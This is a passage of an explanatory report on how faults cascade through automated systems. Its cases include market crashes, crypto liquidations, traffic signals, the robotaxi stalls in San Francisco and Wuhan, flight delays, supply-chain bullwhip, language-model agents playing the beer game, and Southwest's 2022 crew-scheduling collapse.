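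The reversal may also have had a mechanical cause. Futures traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the market. At about 9:39, the rising price brought some large sell orders, posted earlier, into that visible range, and prices began to fall at that moment. Most of those orders never traded. The timing suggests that programs reacted when the orders became visible, although the U.S. Department of the Treasury reports only that the two events coincided.

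The staff found no single trigger in the data they had, which excluded trades between dealers and their customers and trades in interest-rate options. Some market participants suspected that dealers who had sold options were buying bonds to protect themselves as volatility rose, but the staff had little data to check this. Exchange delays also reappeared just before 9:33, when a wave of cancelled orders slowed the futures exchange's processing. It is unknown whether this contributed to the price movement.

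### Forced selling in crypto, 10–11 October 2025

On Friday, October 10, 2025, President Trump triggered a cryptocurrency crash by announcing an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Within a day, Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 to around $105,000 before recovering part of the loss. Some smaller cryptocurrencies briefly lost more than half their value. According to the data company CoinGlass, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million traders within 24 hours.

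Forced closure, or liquidation, is standard on crypto exchanges. A trader with $1,000 can hold a $10,000 position, which is ten times leverage, and a 10% fall in the price then wipes out the deposit. At 20 times leverage a 5% fall is enough, and at five times it takes a 20% fall. The exchange's program closes the position shortly before the deposit is gone, whatever the trader thinks the coin is worth. Because traders use different leverage, one group's forced sales can push the price down to the level at which the next group's begin.

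Whether trading algorithms turn a local shock into a crash depends on market depth. Let K be the value of sales it takes to push the price down by 1%, and D the value of positions that reach their limit and are sold with each further 1% fall. The loop gain is D/K. Suppose, for illustration, that D is $300 million and K is $500 million. The gain is 0.6, so the selling dies out. If market makers remove 60% of their orders, K drops to $200 million and the gain rises to 1.5, so each round of selling triggers a larger one. The withdrawal of market makers can therefore make a stable market unstable, even if no trader has borrowed more.

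Auto-deleveraging, a last resort at some exchanges, may have encouraged that withdrawal. When a forced sale does not cover the losing trader's debt and the exchange's insurance fund cannot make up the difference, these exchanges close profitable positions on the other side. This protects the exchange, but a firm that owns coins and has bet on a lower price as a hedge can lose the hedge in the middle of a crash, which gives it good reason to sell the coins or stop trading.

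Prices also diverged between venues, as Menkveld and Yueshen had found for shares. USDe, a token designed to stay close to one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, while it traded much nearer a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued collateral at prices from its own market, so customers who had used USDe as collateral could lose their positions because of this local fall. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

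The evidence that liquidations added to the fall is strong, because exchanges publish the rules and report many of the closures. How much they added is much less certain. The $19 billion figure measures the size of the positions, not the losses, and is probably too low because some exchanges' public feeds omit closures. It also doesn't distinguish forced sales from sales by people reacting to the tariff news.

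Early explanations of crashes need particular caution. Minutes after the 2010 crash, traders blamed a mistyped order in Procter & Gamble shares, but the futures market had already fallen by the time those shares plunged. Regulators took almost five months to reconstruct what happened, and the investigation of the 2014 swing in Treasury prices took nine. The 2026 market falls that only commentators have explained so far are therefore weak evidence about what trading programs did.

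### What recurs, and what an owner could have seen

The triggers had little in common, but in each crash some programs traded in the direction the price was moving for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. One followed trading volume, others probably followed the price, and the crypto exchanges' programs enforced a borrowing limit. In 2010 and 2014, market depth had also dropped well before the steepest price movement. For October 2025, the evidence of forced selling is clearer than the evidence of when market makers left.

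A market can thin out over days without crashing within minutes. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* found that most E-mini orders close to the current price disappeared over a few days between 24 March and 11 April 2025. The false post about a tariff pause appeared in the same period, and thin markets probably enlarged the price swing that followed.

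The owner of a trading program can usually see depth falling, at least near the current price. In 2010 Waddell & Reed could also see how fast it was selling and how far the price had dropped. But because the market was anonymous, it could not tell that much of the volume its program was following came from fast traders passing contracts to one another. The fast traders could see heavy selling but not that it came from one program with tens of thousands of contracts left to sell. In 2014 futures traders could not even see the large orders waiting beyond the tenth price level. A crypto trader knows the price at which an exchange will close their position, but can only estimate how many other traders are close to their limits.

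So no single owner could have measured the loop gain. An exchange could have seen more, since it has records of every order and account in its own market, but the loops of 2010 and 2014 ran through several markets under different operators. Only investigators with legal access to the combined records could trace them.

Owners could still have limited their part without this information. A minimum price, or a cap on contracts per minute, would have stopped or slowed the 2010 sale whatever the other programs did. The firm would then have carried more of its original risk for longer, which it was trying to avoid. Market makers have no equally simple rule, because a firm that keeps quoting while the others leave takes on the losses they have escaped.

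## How do automated traffic systems spread a local fault?

A price fall can pass between exchanges in milliseconds. A disturbance on the roads spreads through queues of cars over minutes or hours, so people usually notice it in time. It is harder to clear, however, because stopped vehicles block other traffic, including the recovery lorry.

### Queues that block the next junction

A one-lane street 210 metres long, carrying traffic from junction A to junction B, holds 30 queued cars at about seven metres each. Normally, 12 cars a minute enter from A and 12 leave through B. If a lorry breaks down just past B and cuts the outflow to 10, the queue grows by two cars a minute and reaches A after 15 minutes, which traffic engineers call spillback. A can then send in only 10 cars a minute, however long its light stays green. Drivers who enter junction A without room to leave it also block the cross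 street and delay people who weren't heading towards B.

When a stopped lorry causes a street to fill with cars, a signal controller that measures only the queues approaching its own junction can make the congestion worse. It detects a long queue waiting to enter the full street and gives that queue more green time, which few cars can use. The cross street loses that green time, so its queue grows too and may reach the junction behind it. If the full streets form a ring around a block, each queue is waiting for the next one to move, so towing the lorry away no longer frees them.

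In *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams*, Geroliminis and Daganzo (2008) used road-detector and taxi data from central Yokohama to measure how crowding affects traffic across a district. Average flow rose with the number of vehicles in the area up to a point, then fell as more entered. A congested district therefore loses capacity when it has the most traffic to clear.

One remedy is to base each signal partly on the queue in the street ahead. Under "max pressure" control, a signal subtracts the queue already in a street from the queue waiting to enter it, and gives the green light to the traffic with the largest difference. If 20 cars are waiting to enter the full street, which has 30 cars in it, the difference is −10. If eight are waiting to cross into a street with three cars in it, the difference is 5, so the smaller queue gets the green light. *Max pressure control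 of a network of signalized intersections* (Varaiya, 2013) proves that this rule keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any signal plan could do so, even though each signal uses only nearby measurements. But the proof assumes that streets can hold any number of cars, so it does not cover spillback.

### Rerouting everyone at once

Drivers can also spread congestion by avoiding it. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can lengthen every journey, even if it costs nothing to use. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes

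2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Suppose the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The narrow road to A never takes more than 40 minutes, so it always beats the 45-minute road to B. The narrow road from B is likewise always the faster way to finish. Every driver now goes from Start to A to B to End, which takes

4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

Nobody can do better alone, because a driver who goes back to either old route needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

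A coordinator could make the link useful. The best plan sends 500 cars over it and splits the rest evenly between the old routes, which brings the average journey down to 64.7 minutes. But those 500 drivers would take 45 minutes, while everyone else would take 67.5 minutes. A navigation app that gives each user the fastest route can't maintain that split.

Braess's example explains why individually correct recommendations can add up to a bad result, although it is not a cascading failure because nothing breaks. In *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2008), Youn, Gastner and Jeong looked for the effect in models of Boston, New York and London. In their simulations, drivers who each chose the fastest route spent up to about 30% longer travelling than under the best coordinated plan, and closing certain streets would have shortened journeys. Real drivers have less information and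 stronger habits than the simulated ones.

After an accident, the timing of the advice matters as well. Suppose two equal routes normally carry 1,000 cars an hour each, and every extra 100 cars add a minute. An accident elsewhere puts 50 extra cars on the first route and takes 50 off the second, so the first is now a minute slower. If an app responds by moving 50 cars, the routes balance. If it moves 120 before its travel times update, the second route ends up with 70 too many, and a correction in the same proportion then leaves the first with 98 too many. The congestion switches routes every round, and each imbalance is 1.4 times the last (a loop gain of 1.4). The app could prevent this by moving fewer cars at a time or by predicting the effect of its own advice.

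Research on ordinary traffic is more favourable to navigation apps. In *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications*, Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016) modelled Los Angeles with some drivers using apps and others knowing little about minor roads. As more drivers used apps, average travel times and total distance fell, but traffic rose in the towns beside the motorways. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average. Google staff took part in the study. Both results come from models too, and an average over normal traffic is weak evidence about the hour after a major road closes.

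### Signals that learn

A learned signal controller uses reinforcement learning instead of a fixed rule. In the common multi-agent version, a separate learning program, or agent, controls each junction. Every few seconds the agent receives the number of cars on each approach and the state of the lights, then chooses which movements get the next green. Its reward falls as queues or delays grow. Training takes place in a traffic simulator, often the open-source SUMO or the faster CityFlow, because an untrained policy would cause jams on real streets. All the agents learn at the same time, so the conditions each one faces change whenever its neighbours' policies change.

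El-Tantawy, Abdulhai and Abdelgawad (2013) tested their MARLIN-ATSC system in a simulation of 59 junctions in downtown Toronto. Average junction delay fell by 27% when the agents learned independently and by 39% when neighbours coordinated. *Toward A Thousand Lights* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) scaled the approach to 2,510 simulated signals in Manhattan by giving every junction the same neural network and rewarding it for reducing pressure, the quantity in Varaiya's rule.

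These results depend heavily on the test. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) compared several leading methods on street layouts from two German cities. Earlier algorithms performed poorly at irregular junctions and under different assumptions about what the sensors can detect, and a fairly simple method with one learner per junction often beat them.

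Sensor faults are particularly dangerous because a detector stuck at zero gives the same reading as an empty road. An agent that relies on that reading may stop giving the approach a green light, and the undetected queue can then spill back into the next junction, even though every sensor there works. A fixed timetable would have kept giving the approach green time. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) tested learned controllers under sensor failures, demand surges and road incidents, and proposed changes to make them more robust. Such changes help with the faults the designers thought to simulate, but they don't bound what a policy will do in a traffic pattern that neither the designers nor the simulator produced.

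Surtrac, which controls traffic signals in Pittsburgh, is often cited alongside this research, but it does not use a policy learned by trial and error. Each junction computes its own signal timings from the cars it detects and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic to expect. In the first trial, at nine junctions in 2012, its developers measured travel times about 25% shorter than under the previous signal plans. The trial is better evidence of benefit on the road than any simulation, but it did not test a learned controller, and nine junctions are too few to show how a fault would spread through a city-wide system.

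### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo robotaxis stopped at some of the dark junctions and blocked the streets.

Waymo gave its first explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the replies. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a January conference before the state regulator, a company representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled.

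Three weeks later, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) stated that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and replies slowed. Cars that had sent requests waited for replies, some of them at the junction. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or recall them to depots. In all it logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself.

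Such a backlog can grow quickly. Waymo has not published its numbers, but suppose for illustration that the assistants can answer 60 requests a minute and normally get 30. If a blackout raises the number to 75, the queue grows by 15 a minute. After 20 minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach an assistant. A stopped car also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis that then need help too. The blackout was a common cause, but the shared pool of assistants let one car's request delay another's.

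The city's records support part of this account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of the agency and the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. The timing fits a surge that began at about 5 p.m.

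Other incidents fit less well. At 2:20 p.m., well before the surge, firefighters arriving at the burning substation that had caused the outage found a Waymo blocking traffic. Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the company had suspended service. These reports may reflect the remaining backlog, or cars that still had to cross dark junctions on their way to a depot. Waymo's count doesn't resolve this, because it includes stops in ordinary congestion and the filing gives no figure for a normal Saturday for comparison.

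The surge in requests probably caused most of the long waits at dark signals from about 5 p.m., but it did not cause every blockage that day. Waymo has given the same explanation in public, to the regulator and to the city's supervisors, and the timing mostly fits. Confirming it independently would require minute-by-minute data on requests, waiting times and assistants on duty. It is unclear why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set shortly before five that day, and darkness may have increased the cars' uncertainty, though the filing does not mention this.

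The delays also affected emergency dispatchers trying to get the streets cleared. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing in March that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. If so, the overload that stopped the cars also slowed efforts to move them.

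Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful but slightly overstated, because the software's rule to stop and ask created the demand for staff. Waymo now has an alarm that warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Marking an area reduces the load on staff by removing checks, so its safety depends on how well the cars judge dark junctions on their own.

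### Other robotaxi stoppages in 2026

The closest parallel occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in traffic. Reports began at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), which put the local fleet at over 1,000. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, in a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries, but local media described passengers stuck for nearly two hours.

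The police blamed a "system failure", and neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed more by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were to minimise risk. If that is right, the cars all lost the same service at once rather than overloading anything, and extra remote staff could not have helped. The same commentary describes a draft national standard that would require cars to control themselves safely when communication or remote assistance fails. Apollo Go was taking bookings again in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, about four months after the stoppage, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

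Waymo's other interruptions in 2026 were smaller or deliberate. On 4 July about a dozen of its cars got stuck in San Francisco's holiday traffic, and SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some sat there until their batteries ran out. In May the company suspended service in six US cities after cars drove onto flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Such a pause is a safeguard. However, when Waymo paused service again in San Francisco on 18 November, cars had already blocked flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

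In both San Francisco and Wuhan, the cars responded cautiously to uncertainty by stopping. This is usually right for one car on a quiet street, but when a hundred cars stop together on main roads, they cause the spillback described above. Each car's safety case may not have covered so many cars stopping at once.

### How one late aircraft delays others

Flight delays spread mainly through the timetable, because aircraft rarely block each other physically. Suppose an aircraft makes five flights in a day, with 45 minutes on the ground between flights, and staff need 35 of those minutes to prepare it. Each stop can then absorb 10 minutes of delay. If the first flight arrives an hour late, the five flights arrive 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 minutes late, a total of 200 minutes. Cutting the spare time at each stop to five minutes raises the total to 250.

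Delays also spread through crews, who often change aircraft during the day. If the first flight's crew moves to another aircraft with four flights left and the same 10 minutes to spare before each, those flights run 50, 40, 30 and 20 minutes late as well. The total delay rises from 200 minutes to 340, although the second aircraft had no fault and may have been waiting at the gate. Airlines sometimes hold a flight for connecting passengers, which has the same effect.

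A missed take-off slot can lengthen a delay. In Europe, a flight with a slot must normally take off between five minutes before and ten minutes after the assigned time. A flight that is ready 11 minutes late may need a new slot, which in busy airspace could be half an hour later. That wait can add more to the delay than the spare time in the schedule removes at each stop.

*Systemic delay propagation in the US airport network* (Fleurquin, Ramasco and Eguíluz, 2013) presents a model that includes these links and compares it with airline performance data. In the model, crew and passenger connections were the most important internal factor in spreading delays, and there was some risk of network-wide congestion even on normal days. This suggests that an airline that tracks only its aircraft will underestimate how far a delay can spread. It also helps explain why a schedule can collapse once crews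 are in the wrong cities, as Southwest Airlines' did in December 2022.

Machine learning is mostly used in air traffic flow management to make predictions and give advice. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport developed Deep Turnaround, which uses cameras to follow the work around a parked aircraft and predict when it will be ready to leave. Early warning of a delay lets staff request a realistic slot before the flight misses its first one. In 2021, Alaska Airlines began using Flyways, a program that suggests routes around weather and congestion, which dispatchers can accept or reject. Project Bluebird, a British research programme involving the air traffic company NATS, goes further by training agents to direct aircraft in a simulated copy of real airspace, with live trials planned for 2026. The project is more about controlling individual aircraft than managing the flow of traffic across a network.

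Such advice could recreate the navigation apps' problem if many airlines bought it from the same supplier. If flights all take the same route around a storm, they can overload the next sector, the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles. Unlike most road networks, airspace has a central manager that receives flight plans before departure and can refuse some flights a slot. Simultaneous rerouting is therefore easier to catch in the air than on the road, as long as the manager's systems are working, which they were not in the UK in August 2023.

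## How do optimised supply chains and schedules amplify small disturbances?

A disturbance in a supply chain spreads through orders, and it can grow even if nothing breaks and every company follows a sensible ordering rule. Procter & Gamble's managers noticed this with Pampers nappies. Parents bought them at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and the wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated more. The managers called this the bullwhip effect, because a flick of a whip's handle becomes a large movement at the tip.

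### How a forecast enlarges an order

Suppose a shop sells about 100 units a week and waits two weeks for new stock. Its ordering program forecasts weekly sales as the average of the past five weeks. Each week it orders enough to bring the shop's stock, including deliveries on the way, up to two weeks of forecast sales. One week, by chance, the shop sells 110. The forecast rises by 2 and the stock target by 4, so the program orders 114 units: 110 to replace what the shop sold and 4 to reach the new target. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls back by 4, and the program orders 96.

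In general, with a lead time of L weeks and an average over p weeks, each extra unit sold adds 1 + L/p units to one order and takes L/p off a later one. If one week's sales say nothing about the next week's, the variance of the orders (the average squared distance from their mean) satisfies

Var(orders) / Var(sales) ≥ (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) derives this lower bound. The bound is exact for the shop above, where L = 2 and p = 5 give 2.12. Orders vary more if the program also adjusts a safety stock as its forecast errors change. The derivation assumes that a shop can return surplus stock for free, which is unrealistic, but simulations suggest that this assumption makes little difference.

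Doubling the lead time from two weeks to four raises the ratio from 2.12 to 3.88. With a two-week lead time, averaging demand over 20 weeks instead of five lowers the ratio to 1.22, but a lasting change in demand then takes 20 weeks to be fully reflected in the average.

Even equally accurate forecasting methods can differ in how much they amplify changes in sales. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same researchers, compares the moving average with exponential smoothing, a common method that gives recent weeks more weight. When both have the same average forecast error, the shop's ratio is 2.12 with the moving average and 2.87 with smoothing. A program that also looks for a trend makes orders more variable still, even if sales have no trend. A company that chooses forecasting software only for its accuracy can therefore make its suppliers' work harder without noticing.

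The effect builds up along a chain. If three companies use the shop's rule and each sees only the orders it receives, the variance of the third company's orders is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times that of sales. The exact figure is 13.5. The bound is lower because it ignores the tendency of a high order to come five weeks before a low one, which makes the next company's swings larger. After the shop's one busy week, the third company orders 127 units, then 76 five weeks later.

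If the shop shares its sales figures, the variance of the third company's orders falls to 6.28 times that of sales. All three companies now forecast 102 units a week, so none mistakes a customer's restocking for a rise in sales. But each still raises its stock target by 4 units and adds them to its order, so the third company orders 110 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 122. With shared figures the lead times add up (L becomes 6 in the formula), whereas the separate forecasts multiplied each other's errors. The companies could remove the effect completely only by keeping their stock targets fixed, but they would then run short whenever demand really grew.

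Chen and colleagues also list causes other than forecasting, which they take from earlier work by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang. Companies place large orders at intervals to save on delivery, and they stock up during price promotions. Buyers who expect a shortage also order more than they need, because suppliers often ration goods in proportion to orders. These inflated orders make the shortage look worse to other buyers, who can then inflate their own orders.

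### Language models in the beer game

The beer game, invented at MIT in the 1960s, turns this chain into an exercise. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each decides how much beer to order from the next player up the chain, and pays for stock it holds and for orders it cannot yet fill. Deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers order. In the standard version, customers buy four units a week for four weeks and eight from then on. Many players run short and order more, then forget about the beer already on its way and order again, and it all arrives weeks later.

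In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents. They ran each set-up 30 times under identical conditions, with each run lasting 25 simulated weeks, and compared the total costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students.

| Agents in all four roles | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Worst ÷ average |
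|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 1.4 |

Without any tuning, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the students' and Qwen-3 4B's was 77% below. With spending limits, better instructions and shared data, the savings reached 80%. The first two percentages don't quite fit the table, since the 33% figure implies that students averaged about 5,900 and the 77% figure implies about 6,900. By either average, GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than an average student team, though the students' worst games may have been just as bad.

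Students are also a weak baseline. Earlier research found that experienced managers play the game about as well as students do, but many companies leave routine ordering to a formula like the shop's. Outperforming people who forget the beer in transit is weak evidence that an agent would outperform a program that counts it.

The 30 runs differed even though the customers, instructions and rules were the same. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can order different amounts in the same situation. These differences were small at the retailer and much larger at the distributor and factory, and they grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It persisted when customers bought exactly four units every week, although the shop's formula would also have ordered four units every week. The agents therefore created the disturbance as well as amplifying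 it.

The researchers then had the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. This should have steadied the orders if random wording had been the main problem, but the spread remained. They concluded that the models' ordering method was poor because it overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected deliveries in transit, and that repeating the questions reproduced those errors.

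Extra training worked much better. The team used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen-3 4B on the pooled experience of all four roles in simulated games, then used it in every role. Average cost fell by 40%, and the worst run cost less than an average run before training. When the team trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the agents did worse than untrained ones. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from the whole system's results. However, their best results also used each role's own later cost as the reward, so the experiment is stronger evidence for pooling experience than for sharing a goal. Independent companies would find pooling difficult because they would have to give a competitor or customer access to their cost data.

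A simpler remedy was to limit orders by capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. This cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. In other runs from the same study, a budget saved the model only 3% on average, so the benefit may depend on how the cap is set. A real company would also have to set the cap before knowing what customers will buy.

Sharing data had mixed effects. When agents saw current customer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility made the stronger models do worse than with current demand alone, and data on stock levels often increased the swings. People seem to use stock data better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing stock data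 reduced the bullwhip effect among human players but did not eliminate it. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), a separate beer-game study, found that language-model agents were short-sighted much as people are, and coordinated better when they shared information. Whether sharing helps therefore seems to depend on the data shared and the model used.

None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, so newer ones may well order more sensibly. The game is also far simpler than a real supply chain, with one product, fixed delays and a single change in demand. The finding more likely to last is that average cost did not show the runs that would have worried a supplier most.

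### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

An airline's crew schedule can also amplify a disturbance when repairs to the schedule come too late. Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 16,700 flights between 21 and 31 December 2022. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) gives a total of 16,900 cancellations over the holiday period and over two million stranded passengers. A winter storm disrupted every US airline that week, but Southwest's cancellations continued after the weather improved.

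Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, gave the Senate the airline's account in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. The storm hit Denver and Chicago Midway, Southwest's two largest stations and the home bases of a quarter of its crews. The airline had cancelled some flights in advance, but the weather was worse than forecast and it had to cancel many more at short notice. Southwest crews usually work a three-day sequence of flights. If a crew can't leave Denver on Thursday, there is nobody to fly its Friday and Saturday flights from other cities, even in clear weather.

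Normally, software repaired such gaps. It first corrected the schedule of each affected crew member, then looked for people to cover flights without a crew. To plan ahead, it needed an accurate record of who was where. In Southwest Airlines' *Earnings Call Transcript*, Watterson explains that if nobody had repaired a person's schedule before their next assignment began, the software could no longer repair it or assign that person to another flight. The software kept running, but it was working on problems that had already passed.

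This limit made a backlog much more dangerous. Suppose a scheduler can repair a crew member's schedule in one minute with software, but needs ten minutes by hand. While the queue is short, ten schedulers can handle 600 cases an hour. Once the wait is longer than the time before each crew member's next assignment, every case must be repaired by hand, and the same ten schedulers can handle only 60 an hour. The team loses nine-tenths of its capacity when it has the most work, much as a city district lets fewer cars through when it is crowded.

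Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that a second program, Baker, made the backlog worse. Baker rerouted aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews, so its plans could contradict those of the crew software, SkySolver. Each new round of cancellations also made schedulers discard repairs they had just worked out. By 24 December the airline had lost track of some crews. Pilots phoned in to report where they were and waited for hours, as emergency dispatchers did on Waymo's hotline three years later. The records stayed wrong until someone answered.

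Southwest still had people and aircraft, but reserve crews can absorb a disruption only if schedulers know where they are. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers to wherever the airline thought it needed them, and according to Murray, nearly all the cancelled flights had an assigned captain and first officer. The airline also flew 517 aircraft empty to reposition them, some on routes it had cancelled for passengers.

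On 26 December Southwest gave up repairing the schedule flight by flight. It cut departures from a holiday peak of about 4,000 a day to about 1,500 for three days, used the time to move crews and aircraft into position, and returned to a normal schedule on 30 December. The cut probably did ignore crew availability and break more connections between crews and aircraft, as Murray objects, but it also stopped the new cancellations that had kept the records out of date.

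The union and Southwest disagree about who was to blame. The union points to years of underinvestment and to a similar breakdown in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations. It adds that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble. Watterson told investors that those airlines had never asked the supplier to fix the gap. Both statements can be true, because the gap matters only to an airline that falls far enough behind. In its final review, Southwest Airlines (2023) lists winter equipment, waves of late cancellations and poor communication between teams as the root causes. Both sides were defending their own record, but they agree that the storm led to a week of cancellations because late changes came faster than staff could handle them, the records then became wrong, and the software could no longer help.

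The supplier has since provided an upgrade that can work through a backlog of broken crew schedules. Southwest has trained extra staff for surges and set clearer criteria for when managers must step in. The clearer criteria may matter most, because the 2022 cut in flights came two days after crew scheduling had been overwhelmed.

### When one company's failure stops others

Southwest could at least cut its whole schedule, because it owned every part of it. Nobody has that power over a network of separate companies, and until recently hardly anyone could see such a network in detail. Economists mostly worked with industry totals, which cannot show that two car makers depend on the same small supplier.

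In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) reconstructed Hungary's supply network from value added tax records. The records gave the tax on sales between pairs of companies, with names replaced by codes, and the researchers calculated the value of the goods from the tax. They kept pairs that had traded at least twice, which left 91,595 companies for 2017.

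They then simulated removing one company at a time. The removed company's customers lose an input and its suppliers lose a buyer, so both cut production, which affects their own customers and suppliers. The simulation gives each company an economic systemic risk index, which is the share of the network's output that its failure would affect if no other company replaced its supply or demand.

Much depends on how a company responds to a missing input. For a manufacturer, the model treats physical goods as essential, so that

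output = the smallest of (input₁/a₁, input₂/a₂, …),

where each a is the amount of that input needed for one unit of output. A tyre factory that receives half its usual rubber makes half as many tyres, however much steel it has. Services such as consulting are non-essential, and losing one reduces output only in part. The model also assumes that customers can replace a supplier with a small market share more easily than one with a large share.

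The index was about 23% for 32 companies, 0.035% of the total. Another 31 were above 5%, and only 165 in all exceeded 1%. About two-thirds of the 32 depend on one another so closely that if one fails, the others fail too, so the damage is the same whichever fails first. The rest supply that group, directly or indirectly.

Size was a poor guide to which companies were among the 32. Among ordinary companies, larger ones tended to have a higher index, but one of the 32 might trade 10,000 times as much as another. A regulator who monitored only the largest companies would miss some of the most dangerous ones. A small company may not know that it is one of them, because it sees its own customers but not the companies that depend on those customers.

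The figures depend on the production rule. If every input is essential to every company, 66 companies have an index of about 42%, and if no input is essential, the high-risk group disappears. Diem and colleagues consider their middle case the realistic one, but it assigns essential inputs by industry and assumes that each company makes a single product. The 23% also comes from a simulation in which nobody works around the failure, whereas real customers would look for substitutes.

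The data cover only trade within Hungary, so links to foreign suppliers are missing altogether. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025), which uses the same kind of data, notes that in 2017 companies had to report only transactions with more than 1 million forints (about $3,500) of tax. Purchases of a cheap part could fall below that threshold even if running out of it would stop a production line.

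The researchers suggest that a second supplier could make a few of the riskiest links safer. The companies concerned have little reason to pay for one, because most of the benefit would go to others, as with the machine part that the shop's formula understocked. Lean production instead encourages companies to use fewer suppliers and hold smaller stocks.

The model may also understate the danger from transport, banking and computing companies. It classes their services as non-essential, so in the model a haulier, a payment firm or a shared cloud provider could stop work without completely halting any factory.

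## Can a failure pass between finance, transport and logistics?

Hauliers, payment firms and cloud providers each serve many industries, so when one of them stops, businesses whose own systems are working can stop too. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) introduced a now-standard classification of such links into four kinds: physical, cyber, geographic and logical.

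A dependence is physical when one system uses what another produces or delivers. A warehouse, for example, runs out of stock if the lorries stop. A dependence is cyber when a system needs information from a network, as when a port holds a container because the message confirming payment has not arrived. A dependence is geographic when one local event can damage both systems. A fire in a railway tunnel can stop the trains and destroy a cable that carries share prices.

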